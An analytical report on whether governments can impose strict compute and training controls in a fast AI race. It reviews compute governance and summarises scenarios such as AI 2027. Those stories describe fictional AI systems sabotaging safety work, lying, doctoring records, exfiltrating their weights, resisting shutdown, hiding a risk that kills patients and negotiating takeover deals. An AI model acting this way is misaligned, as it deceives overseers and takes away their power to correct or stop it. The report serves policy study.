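# Whether governments can impose strict compute and training controls during a rapid AI capability race

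## What are strict controls on compute and training, and what would have to go right to impose them?

Strict controls on compute and training are binding government limits on who may train large AI models, how large the training may be and which chips may be used, backed by inspections and penalties for cheating. Compute is computing power, most of it from specialised AI chips. Companies and states are racing to build more capable AI, and some of the people building it now want a way to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found the word "pace" vague enough to cover many policies, including strict controls and measures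 that would not restrict training.

### Training a model and running it

A training run is the process that produces a model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4×10^14 FLOP a second in real training. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take one chip some 40,000 years, or 100,000 chips about five months.

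A training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running it, called inference, takes far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk.) The weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies and intermediate versions on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. Most proposals therefore try to prevent a dangerous model from being created, since policing it afterwards would mean monitoring every small cluster able to run it.

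The same chips also run research experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could therefore obey a rule that only caps the size of a single run and still continue most of its research.

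A fixed cap also loosens over time, even if nobody breaks it, because algorithmic progress makes it possible to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a government set its cap at a tenth of the level it considers dangerous, that margin would last about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast rate. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, but the estimates are too far apart to say with confidence how often. If the trend continued long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would then be useless.

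### Why regulators look to chips

AI development also needs data, methods and skilled people, but these are hard to count and easy to move, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives an early full statement of the case for governing compute, based on four properties: outsiders can detect large clusters, chip owners can deny a user access, governments can measure compute, and very few firms make the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) focuses on the companies that provide compute to AI developers, which could protect intellectual property, keep records, verify what their customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

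The AI chip supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership of the chips is almost as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held a combined 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies like these, so an order to a handful of such companies would affect them too.

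Large AI data centers are hard to hide. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average of about 800. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits. In late 2025, the 13 large US sites in the database held only about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. A government able to demand sales records should do much better than outsiders with satellite images, but finding the largest sites does little to locate the rest of the chips.

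### From reporting rules to an international halt

Reporting is the mildest requirement a government can impose. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026 that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act already requires incident reporting, but the early experience is not encouraging. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

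Safety tests are a stricter control. In the United States, the natural tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself has proposed making CAISI the main federal evaluator of frontier models. Tests constrain developers only if failing them has consequences, and the usual proposal is to block the model's release.

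Blocking a model's release does not slow AI development inside the laboratories. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes such delays from pacing because the company keeps training, and capabilities grow as fast as before. The company can also use the unreleased model to build the next one.

Controls on compute and training are strict when the state limits training itself. The simplest is a cap on the size of training runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, describes several others. A government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which amounts to a pause. It could require 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Or it could forbid companies to use any model in AI research until nine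 months after its training ended. These rules would cover experiments that a cap on single runs would miss, but they would require auditors with deep access to the companies. The group thinks the US government could impose some form of pacing today with little preparation. That view is at the optimistic end of the range, and it depends on powers that a court might not find in existing law.

A state takeover of the chips would be stricter than these limits, and an international halt would be stricter still. In the halt Barnett describes, states would ban training above a compute threshold and gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, provided none was already catastrophically dangerous.

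### Control to win and control to stop

If the US government took over the country's largest data centres in 2028, it might pool the chips for one enormous training run, hoping to reach superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every kind of mental work) before China. Or it might end frontier training and use the chips to run existing models. The legal orders, guards and chip inventory could look much the same in either case.

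Forecasts often fail to distinguish these two outcomes. Someone who puts a 60% chance on "the government takes control of frontier compute" has not said whether they expect AI development to slow down. A government that takes control to win the AI race restricts who may train, but it exempts the largest project in the country. Loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or shut down powerful AI systems, is most likely to start in that exempt project.

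*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, sorts possible government responses into four types and rates each against four dangers. In the table, "lock-in" means a lasting bad order, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Response | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the joint means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
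| US National Project | The US races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals hold each other back by threatening to wreck dangerous projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgements, and the team openly favours a halt. Its low risk scores in the first row seem to be for a halt that works. The team lists "Difficult to implement" as a drawback, but this does not visibly raise any of the risk scores, whereas the National Project's scores do reflect the ways it could go wrong. A reader who thinks AI systems will be easy to control would also change the scores in the loss-of-control column. The four categories are useful even without the scores.

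These approaches also overlap in practice. The MIRI team expects some mixture, and notes that a National Project could turn into a halt if its leaders became alarmed. Both require many of the same capabilities, such as securing model weights, tracking chips and monitoring rivals. Building these capabilities therefore keeps the option of stopping open, but it also makes racing easier for a government that prefers to race.

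### Why fast progress shortens the time to act

The progress multiplier is the usual measure of how much AI speeds up its own development. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by comparing a leading AI project that uses AI in its research with the same project working without AI, where neither adds much compute. If the first makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as the second makes in five, the multiplier is 5.

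AI's multiplier on the overall pace of research rises more slowly than its speed at any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an AI matching the best human coders, run fast and in many copies, would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. They still give it a multiplier of only 5, because researchers must wait for experiments to run and decide which to try next. Their multiplier is 25 for an AI as good as the best human researchers, 250 for one vastly better at research, and 2,000 for superintelligence. They estimate that humans alone would need 19 years to get from the AI that matches the best researchers to the vastly better one. With AI doing the research, their median estimate is about four months.

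If a law takes six months to pass, laboratories would make two and a half years of human-pace algorithmic progress in that time at a multiplier of 5, and more than twelve years of it at 25. The tenfold safety margin under a training cap, which lasted two years at the slow rate of progress, would last about five months at a multiplier of 5.

The high numbers are guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers a milder case in which progress is three times as fast as before for two years. The current speed-up is smaller still. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast at coding, which implies a smaller gain for research as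 a whole. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress found that the wider evidence was mixed. Anthropic's own measurements showed its recent models above the old trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up. So governments have yet to face most of this pressure, and may never do so.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts China about six and a half months behind the United States, with roughly a sixteenth of America's AI compute.

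### Six conditions

Six things have to go right for strict controls to be imposed during such a race and to hold. They are linked, since a frightening incident could change leaders' minds in several capitals at once, and a year's delay makes both the chips and the weights harder to contain.

1. Leaders must want restraint. Wanting control of AI is not enough, since a leader can want it in order to win.
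2. They must have the legal power to stop a training run. Authority to demand reports or hold back a product does not reach that far.
3. They must act in time, which means noticing the danger, agreeing on it and issuing an enforceable order while the multiplier is still low.
4. They must be able to find the chips and check what they are doing. Inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted inference on the same hardware, against people with good reason to fool them.
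5. They must bind their rivals. Barnett argues that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind, so that lasting restraint needs mutual inspection. ChinaTalk's analysis is more relaxed: Chinese laboratories lean so heavily on American advances that the United States could probably slow down a good deal and keep its lead. Even if that is right, it buys a limited period, and a halt lasting many years would still need China.
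6. They must do all this before control becomes impossible, for instance because the weights of a dangerous model have spread or because AI can do the forbidden research on a small, hidden cluster. Barnett sees no clear marker for that point, and governments may recognise it only after passing it.

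## What do the race scenarios say governments will do?

The most detailed guesses about how governments would behave in a fast AI race are stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to 2030. OpenBrain represents whichever firm is ahead, and the fictional DeepCent is its Chinese rival. The team wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and repeatedly scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-playing wargame. Officials in the story get several chances to limit training but take other, fairly consistent actions instead.

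In the scenario, China is the first to act, and in mid-2026 its leader, worried about falling behind, begins to nationalise AI research. A collective led by DeepCent soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and most new chips go to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant. These measures are meant to help China catch up, and no one in its government is trying to slow AI development.

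### From a shelved memo to a seizure plan

The US government faces its first real decision in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the government's AI testing institute. OpenBrain does this because only the executive branch could stop the company. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project rules out Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

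Agent-2 already triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, but officials care most about its skill at hacking. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President's advisers, who come from the tech industry, warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The President sets the memo aside and adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, and nobody in the scene proposes a limit on training.

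Chinese spies then steal Agent-2's weights. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious damage.

By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3. His advisers agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, is probably imminent. They disagree about what that means, so they keep focusing on security. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. Most do, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and staff who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might blow the whistle. The measure is meant to stop Chinese spies, but it misses the last one and removes some of the people most likely to raise an alarm.

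Allies learn little. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company. OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house, so the institute doesn't see them.

In July the other American AI companies realise they can no longer compete and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. This is the only time in the story that a powerful industry lobby wants limits on frontier AI, though its motive is commercial. OpenBrain responds by releasing a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. Public disapproval of the company (60% disapprove and 25% approve) changes little.

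The White House grasps the scale of the problem only in August, when OpenBrain's progress multiplier has reached 25. Officials offer the public job training and unemployment insurance, tighten restrictions on chip exports, and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which finally catches the spy. They also draw up plans in case America's lead shrinks. The main plan relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The government would take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. The Pentagon also prepares plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centres.

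A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI system goes rogue, but it gets little beyond an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but their superiors would rather extend America's lead. China is losing the race and has good reason to want a treaty, but its overtures produce no agreement.

### One vote, two endings

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, is sabotaging work meant to keep AI systems under control. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's multiplier is now about 50, so OpenBrain makes roughly a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

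A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause. The White House amends OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but decides against it when employees protest.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would lose the American lead, unless the government bombs the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring while development continues at almost full speed. Even the cautious option would only stop the use of one model at one company, without capping training or placing inspectors anywhere else.

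In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. In November China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, partly because his researchers have frightened him. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

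In the race ending, the government does not seize the other companies' chips. OpenBrain keeps its lead without them, and humans gradually give Agent-5 control of OpenBrain's compute because its advice is excellent and China is close behind. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but it almost always gets it. The American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a peace treaty that requires both countries to replace their chips. The new chips run a joint successor to the two systems that serves neither country, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

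In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, two of the six committee members who had voted to keep racing vote the other way, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the private channel between copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. But Safer-1 is much less capable, with a research progress multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70, and the switch uses up the American lead.

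The President then carries out the August plan. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their chief executives cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

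An order closes five frontier projects to speed up the sixth, though the closure looks like a strict control. In December China again seeks a mutual slowdown. Both countries have been working on ways to check compliance, but neither trusts the checks enough or wants to be seen giving in, so they make no deal. In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3, a later model, for advice, and he chooses to race hard over its other two options, holding back or making a deal.

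In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, six months after the vote to slow down. In the race ending, Agent-5 is wildly superintelligent by mid-2028. The slowdown therefore seems to delay superintelligence by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all. The slowdown still matters because OpenBrain uses the time to switch to a design it can understand, and its later models follow instructions.

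Only a few people keep control of the compute in this ending. The AI Futures Project says in its summary that the superintelligence answers to senior OpenBrain and government officials, which gives them power over humanity's fate. The United States and China reach a treaty in July 2028, negotiated by their AI systems. China's system is misaligned and betrays its government during the negotiations.

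### A more competent government

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which Steven Veld reruns the AI 2027 scenario with two large changes. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not accept being switched off. Veld also makes the US government somewhat more competent and AI slightly easier to align.

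Close competition pushes the companies to release their best agents early, which leads to a public accident. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the model removes a rarely used safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. The model's logs show that it had recognised the risk and did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a long-debated law requiring AGI companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security testing, and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. All this happens by June, four months before the public hears of any danger at OpenBrain.

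When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President orders a test in which Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, examine each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and after a week the experts still can't be sure whether it is hostile. They conclude that if it is, further training probably couldn't repair it. The White House decides not to run a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy, which is a firmer response to uncertain evidence than any government makes in *AI 2027*.

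The order comes too late because Agent-4, which handled much of OpenBrain's security, had let Chinese hackers steal its weights weeks earlier without anyone noticing. China also decides to freeze its copies, but before the freeze, Agent-4 sends itself to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world.

In November US intelligence learns that DeepCent has pulled ahead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. Agent-4 then publishes its weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments. The US government threatens sanctions on any country that hosts Agent-4, and sets aside 15% of America's AI compute for countries that let US auditors inspect their large data centres. More than a dozen countries refuse, including India, Brazil and Russia, and start using Agent-4.

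The crisis peaks in December, when an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, which estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, offer Elara-3 a settlement. Elara-3 reports it to the White House, which accepts. The public part of the settlement is an arms control treaty. At the start of 2028, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips and ban AI research. They replace the ban with a speed limit at the end of the year. The secret part gives the two misaligned systems three-quarters of the resources in space and leaves the rest to humanity, which survives.

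The strictest controls in either story therefore come about because hostile AI systems want a truce. The US government had done much of what its critics would ask for: it passed a law after the first deaths, tested the suspect model and shut it down on a balance of probabilities. But the shutdown order covered only OpenBrain's copies, and other governments were free to run the rest. To contain Agent-4, officials would have had to act before the theft, when the evidence was weaker, or keep the model away from its own security. The shutdown also left the United States behind a rival that had learned from the stolen copy. The President responded by concentrating compute in one company, much as he does in *AI 2027*.

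Veld chose to explore a scenario in which Agent-4 resists, so the story isn't evidence of how likely resistance is. It does show that a shutdown order depends on good security beforehand.

### An earlier forecast and a wider set of futures

The idea that the US government would take over AI development to win the race is older than *AI 2027*. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence and forecast a formal government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI in its 2024 report. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which quotes this recommendation, suggests that the Defense Production Act might provide the authority.

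Two years after Aschenbrenner's forecast, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rated it still open. National-security agencies were getting more involved in AI, but there was no project, and the deadline had not passed.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers a wider range, with five scenarios that have two endings each. The scenarios vary in whether AI progress speeds up or levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or many compete. In *Plateau*, progress stalls in 2026 and strategists stop expecting AI to give anyone a decisive military edge. One of its endings has a late breakthrough. An American company publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards against misuse, a research collective removes the safeguards, and criminals use the modified model for a wave of automated hacking.

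In one scenario, the United States, the European Union and China hastily pass matching laws in 2028 against openly publishing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The laws don't restrict training, and nobody can recall the weights already online. But the three powers do legislate together, which they never do in *AI 2027* before superintelligent systems negotiate for them. One plausible reason is that they have stopped seeing AI as the key to military dominance, so each has less to lose by agreeing.

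In the Centre's *Big AI* scenario, scandals over faked video and audio push the United States towards restricting open models in 2027, and investors demand closed systems. Both pressures strengthen a few large firms. In one ending, those firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. A state that waits too long could lose its authority to companies well before any AI system escapes human control.

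### What the scenarios assume about leaders

| Story | What prompts the state to act | What it does with compute | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Stolen weights, then a leaked memo | Plans a seizure | Nothing that binds OpenBrain's training |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same | Merges rivals' compute into OpenBrain | One model, and OpenBrain's rivals |
| Competing AIs | Hospital deaths, then a leaked memo | Merges OpenBrain's compute into Elaris | One model, then nearly all training under a treaty |
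| *Plateau*, late breakthrough | A wave of hacking | Leaves it with its owners | Open publication of large models |

In both 2027 stories, leaders put beating China first. In *AI 2027*, they nearly always reject caution on the grounds that DeepCent is close behind. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026, and it narrowed the gap partly through the theft of Agent-2. If OpenBrain had protected its weights, the October committee might have had several months of lead to use for safety work. Even a leader whose first priority was beating China could then have voted to slow down.

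Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that governments will face intense pressure to intervene once AI masters cyberwarfare. He expects them to treat AI companies rather like uranium miners, without fully nationalising them. But he thinks the same capability would hurt the case for a pause, because no government would want to fall behind a rival's army of automated hackers.

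The scenarios also assume that governments act late. In *AI 2027* the multiplier is about 3 when the President shelves the memo, 25 when officials draft the seizure plan and around 50 when the committee votes. Veld's government moves faster, but only after four deaths. Secrecy explains part of the difference. OpenBrain uses its best models internally, so outsiders see no accident, whereas NeuroMorph's early release causes harm that voters can understand.

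When governments in the race scenarios do act, they tend to merge AI projects before they limit training. In AI 2027, consolidation gives the President a stronger national champion, OpenBrain more chips, and its rivals' executives seats on the oversight committee. A limit on training would offer none of them anything comparable, and it would need a treaty to last. Even a cautious leader has some reason to consolidate, since one project is easier to monitor than six, but in the scenario's slowdown ending the merged project goes on to race.

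The agreement among these forecasts should count for less than it seems to. Veld worked with the *AI 2027* team and kept most of its scenario's setting, and Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both came from OpenAI. The forecasts share assumptions about how decisive AI will be, and the rest of their predictions follow fairly naturally from those assumptions. In the *Plateau* ending, where AI matters less to military strategy, governments act late and don't consolidate anything.

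### Lucky breaks in the slowdown ending

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, writes in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that he doesn't take the slowdown scenario very seriously and finds the race far more realistic. He doubts several of the steps that keep humans alive in the slowdown.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down. Harms instead expects Agent-4 to escape its data centres as a precaution, since it would probably have read *AI 2027* and would know what an oversight committee might do. He thinks countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would gladly host it. Much the same happens in Veld's scenario.

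Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. He argues that leaders used to managing people will tend to conclude that the AI needs better oversight, when it may need a fundamentally different design. He holds this view tentatively, since someone with an engineering background might persuade them otherwise. He expects the warnings to be so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them.

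Cooperation is the third weak point. If one country rolls back its models, Harms expects the other to overtake it. If both pause, he expects people on both sides to do research in secret, and enthusiasts to take the models abroad and start new projects. He thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get. He also finds the calm American election of 2028 implausible, with so much power at stake.

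His account of the government is otherwise close to the one in *AI 2027*. He finds both the Oversight Committee and partial nationalisation through defence contracts plausible. In the future he considers most plausible, the White House carries out a de facto takeover in response to reports that China has taken the lead. He and the *AI 2027* team both expect the government to take control in order to win, but they disagree about whether it would ever stop.

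Kokotajlo and colleagues concede it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. They also say that seizing rivals' data centres would be a political and legal nightmare if the chief executives fought it. In their scenario, the executives cooperate.

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the continuation it found most plausible. It then returned to the same branching point and looked for the most likely path on which humans stay in control. It explains in a footnote that this was harder because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The 6–4 vote to slow down is therefore a premise the good ending needed, not a forecast that a real committee would be closely split, and the two endings should not be read as equally likely.

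The AI Futures Project says it was aiming for predictive accuracy, and neither ending is a recommendation. The team prefers slowing down to racing but rejects many of the choices in both endings. It left its own recommendations for later work, including *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026).

### The record so far

The first big decision in Washington in *AI 2027* falls in February 2027, so most of the story's political predictions can't be checked yet. Some of what it describes already happens. In the story, the leading company shows its models to government testers before the public sees them, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* confirms that frontier developers already work with CAISI on tests before deployment. OpenBrain, the story's leading company, also courts the White House, partly because a friendly administration could override state laws. OpenAI's blueprint, published in June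 2026, asks for federal rules that would override them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it appeared one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

Congress has been more active than it is in *AI 2027*, where it does little about AI until the October leak. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared in that same period, but it is still far from being a law that could stop a training run.

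AI 2027's prediction of one dominant American company has held up worse. Veld wrote his scenario partly because several firms were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If that continues, the government will have no obvious company to give the chips to, and companies may release dangerous models earlier, where the public can see what goes wrong. The predictions about China have had mixed results. AI 2027 put DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026, very close to the 80,000 Hours estimate of the real gap. But it gives China a seventh of America's AI compute in August 2027, more than twice the share that 80,000 Hours found. So an American president may have more room to slow down than the one in the story, provided the model weights stay secure.

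FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, had expected superhuman coders to arrive later than in the scenario, partly because it thought governments would intervene. A year later, it viewed the scenario as a whole more favorably and found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

The dates in *AI 2027* are less certain than the title implies. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, and that the team's median forecasts were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held from April 2025 onwards, the committee's vote would move from October 2027 to about February 2029, just after the next presidential inauguration. The team has since moved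 its forecasts slightly earlier, so the decision could still fall to the current president.

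## What does a scenario have to assume to end in strict controls?

In the race scenarios, the only limits on training that bind every major power come from treaties that AI systems negotiate. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, human leaders impose such limits deliberately. The story is a recommendation, not a prediction, though the team thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' intervention.

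### A slowdown with a booming economy

Plan A begins much like *AI 2027*. In the late 2020s, several alarming incidents convince the US government that it is losing control of events. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, calls these "Mythos moments," after the Anthropic model that had already unsettled Washington. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes that the United States and China regulate AI jointly, and China agrees.

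Under the deal, both countries first declare their chips and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, while chip factories sell only to licensed customers. By the scenario's estimate, this covers all but a percent or two of existing chips. While the system is being set up, the world stops all new training runs and uses its chips for inference.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on model capability that the two governments set and raise together. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them, but they have to make their research public. Other countries have little say in the rules but accept them in return for a share of the benefits.

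Around 2035 the governments almost stop raising the ceiling. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* explains that AI by then matches the top human experts at almost all tasks. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. They work inside guarded data centres because nobody yet trusts them. In 2040 the researchers are confident enough to give AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while humans still run ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows.

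Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" supports everyone else.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave four principles for the deal in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026): buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. He expects AI to spread largely by itself, since other companies can catch up if they can read the leaders' research and nobody is racing ahead.

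Making the deal reversible requires a stranger arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction. Compute keeps growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as many chips. In the scenario, America therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country's are within easy reach of the other. The chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted permission. If the deal fails, each country is supposed to wreck its own exposed data centres before the other can seize them, and both fall back on a reserve of compute about as large as what they had at the start.

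### A wise president by stipulation

Alexander acknowledges that the scenario makes America wise and far-sighted "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes cheating when that benefits them. The scenario therefore includes long arguments that China would accept the deal, mainly because it is losing the race, and that inspectors would catch a hidden project. It does not include an argument that an American president would want the deal.

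This makes Plan A a conditional forecast. It is some evidence about what could happen if the White House wanted restraint, but almost none about whether the White House will want it. Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kokotajlo telling Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

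The stipulation also covers much more than one decision. Between 2029 and 2040 the United States would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and either could bring in someone who would rather win the race. In the story, trustworthy AI forecasters help voters and politicians see which policies will work, which is a hope about both technology and politics. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects to how quickly the president compels the laboratories to comply, reorganises the country's compute, negotiates inspections and commits the United States to a ten-year regime. The story's authors expect the leading AI companies to fight the deal, but the story doesn't show how the president beats them.

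One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the government in the scenario never takes over the AI companies. If voters fear those companies, a candidate can promise to seize them, which is easier to explain than a treaty with China. In *AI 2027*, where the same team was trying to predict what a president would do, he merges the companies' chips into one project. The team now says that it doesn't think nationalisation is the best response, which is a good reason not to recommend it, but a president might still choose it.

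The scenario's dates are also optimistic. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that this happens before the next president takes office in January 2029. In that case, the deal would have to stop an intelligence explosion already under way. Since publishing Plan A, he has come to think that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Like ChinaTalk, he argues that slowing American progress also slows China's. Regulating at home first would save time, but the plan would depend even more on the American president.

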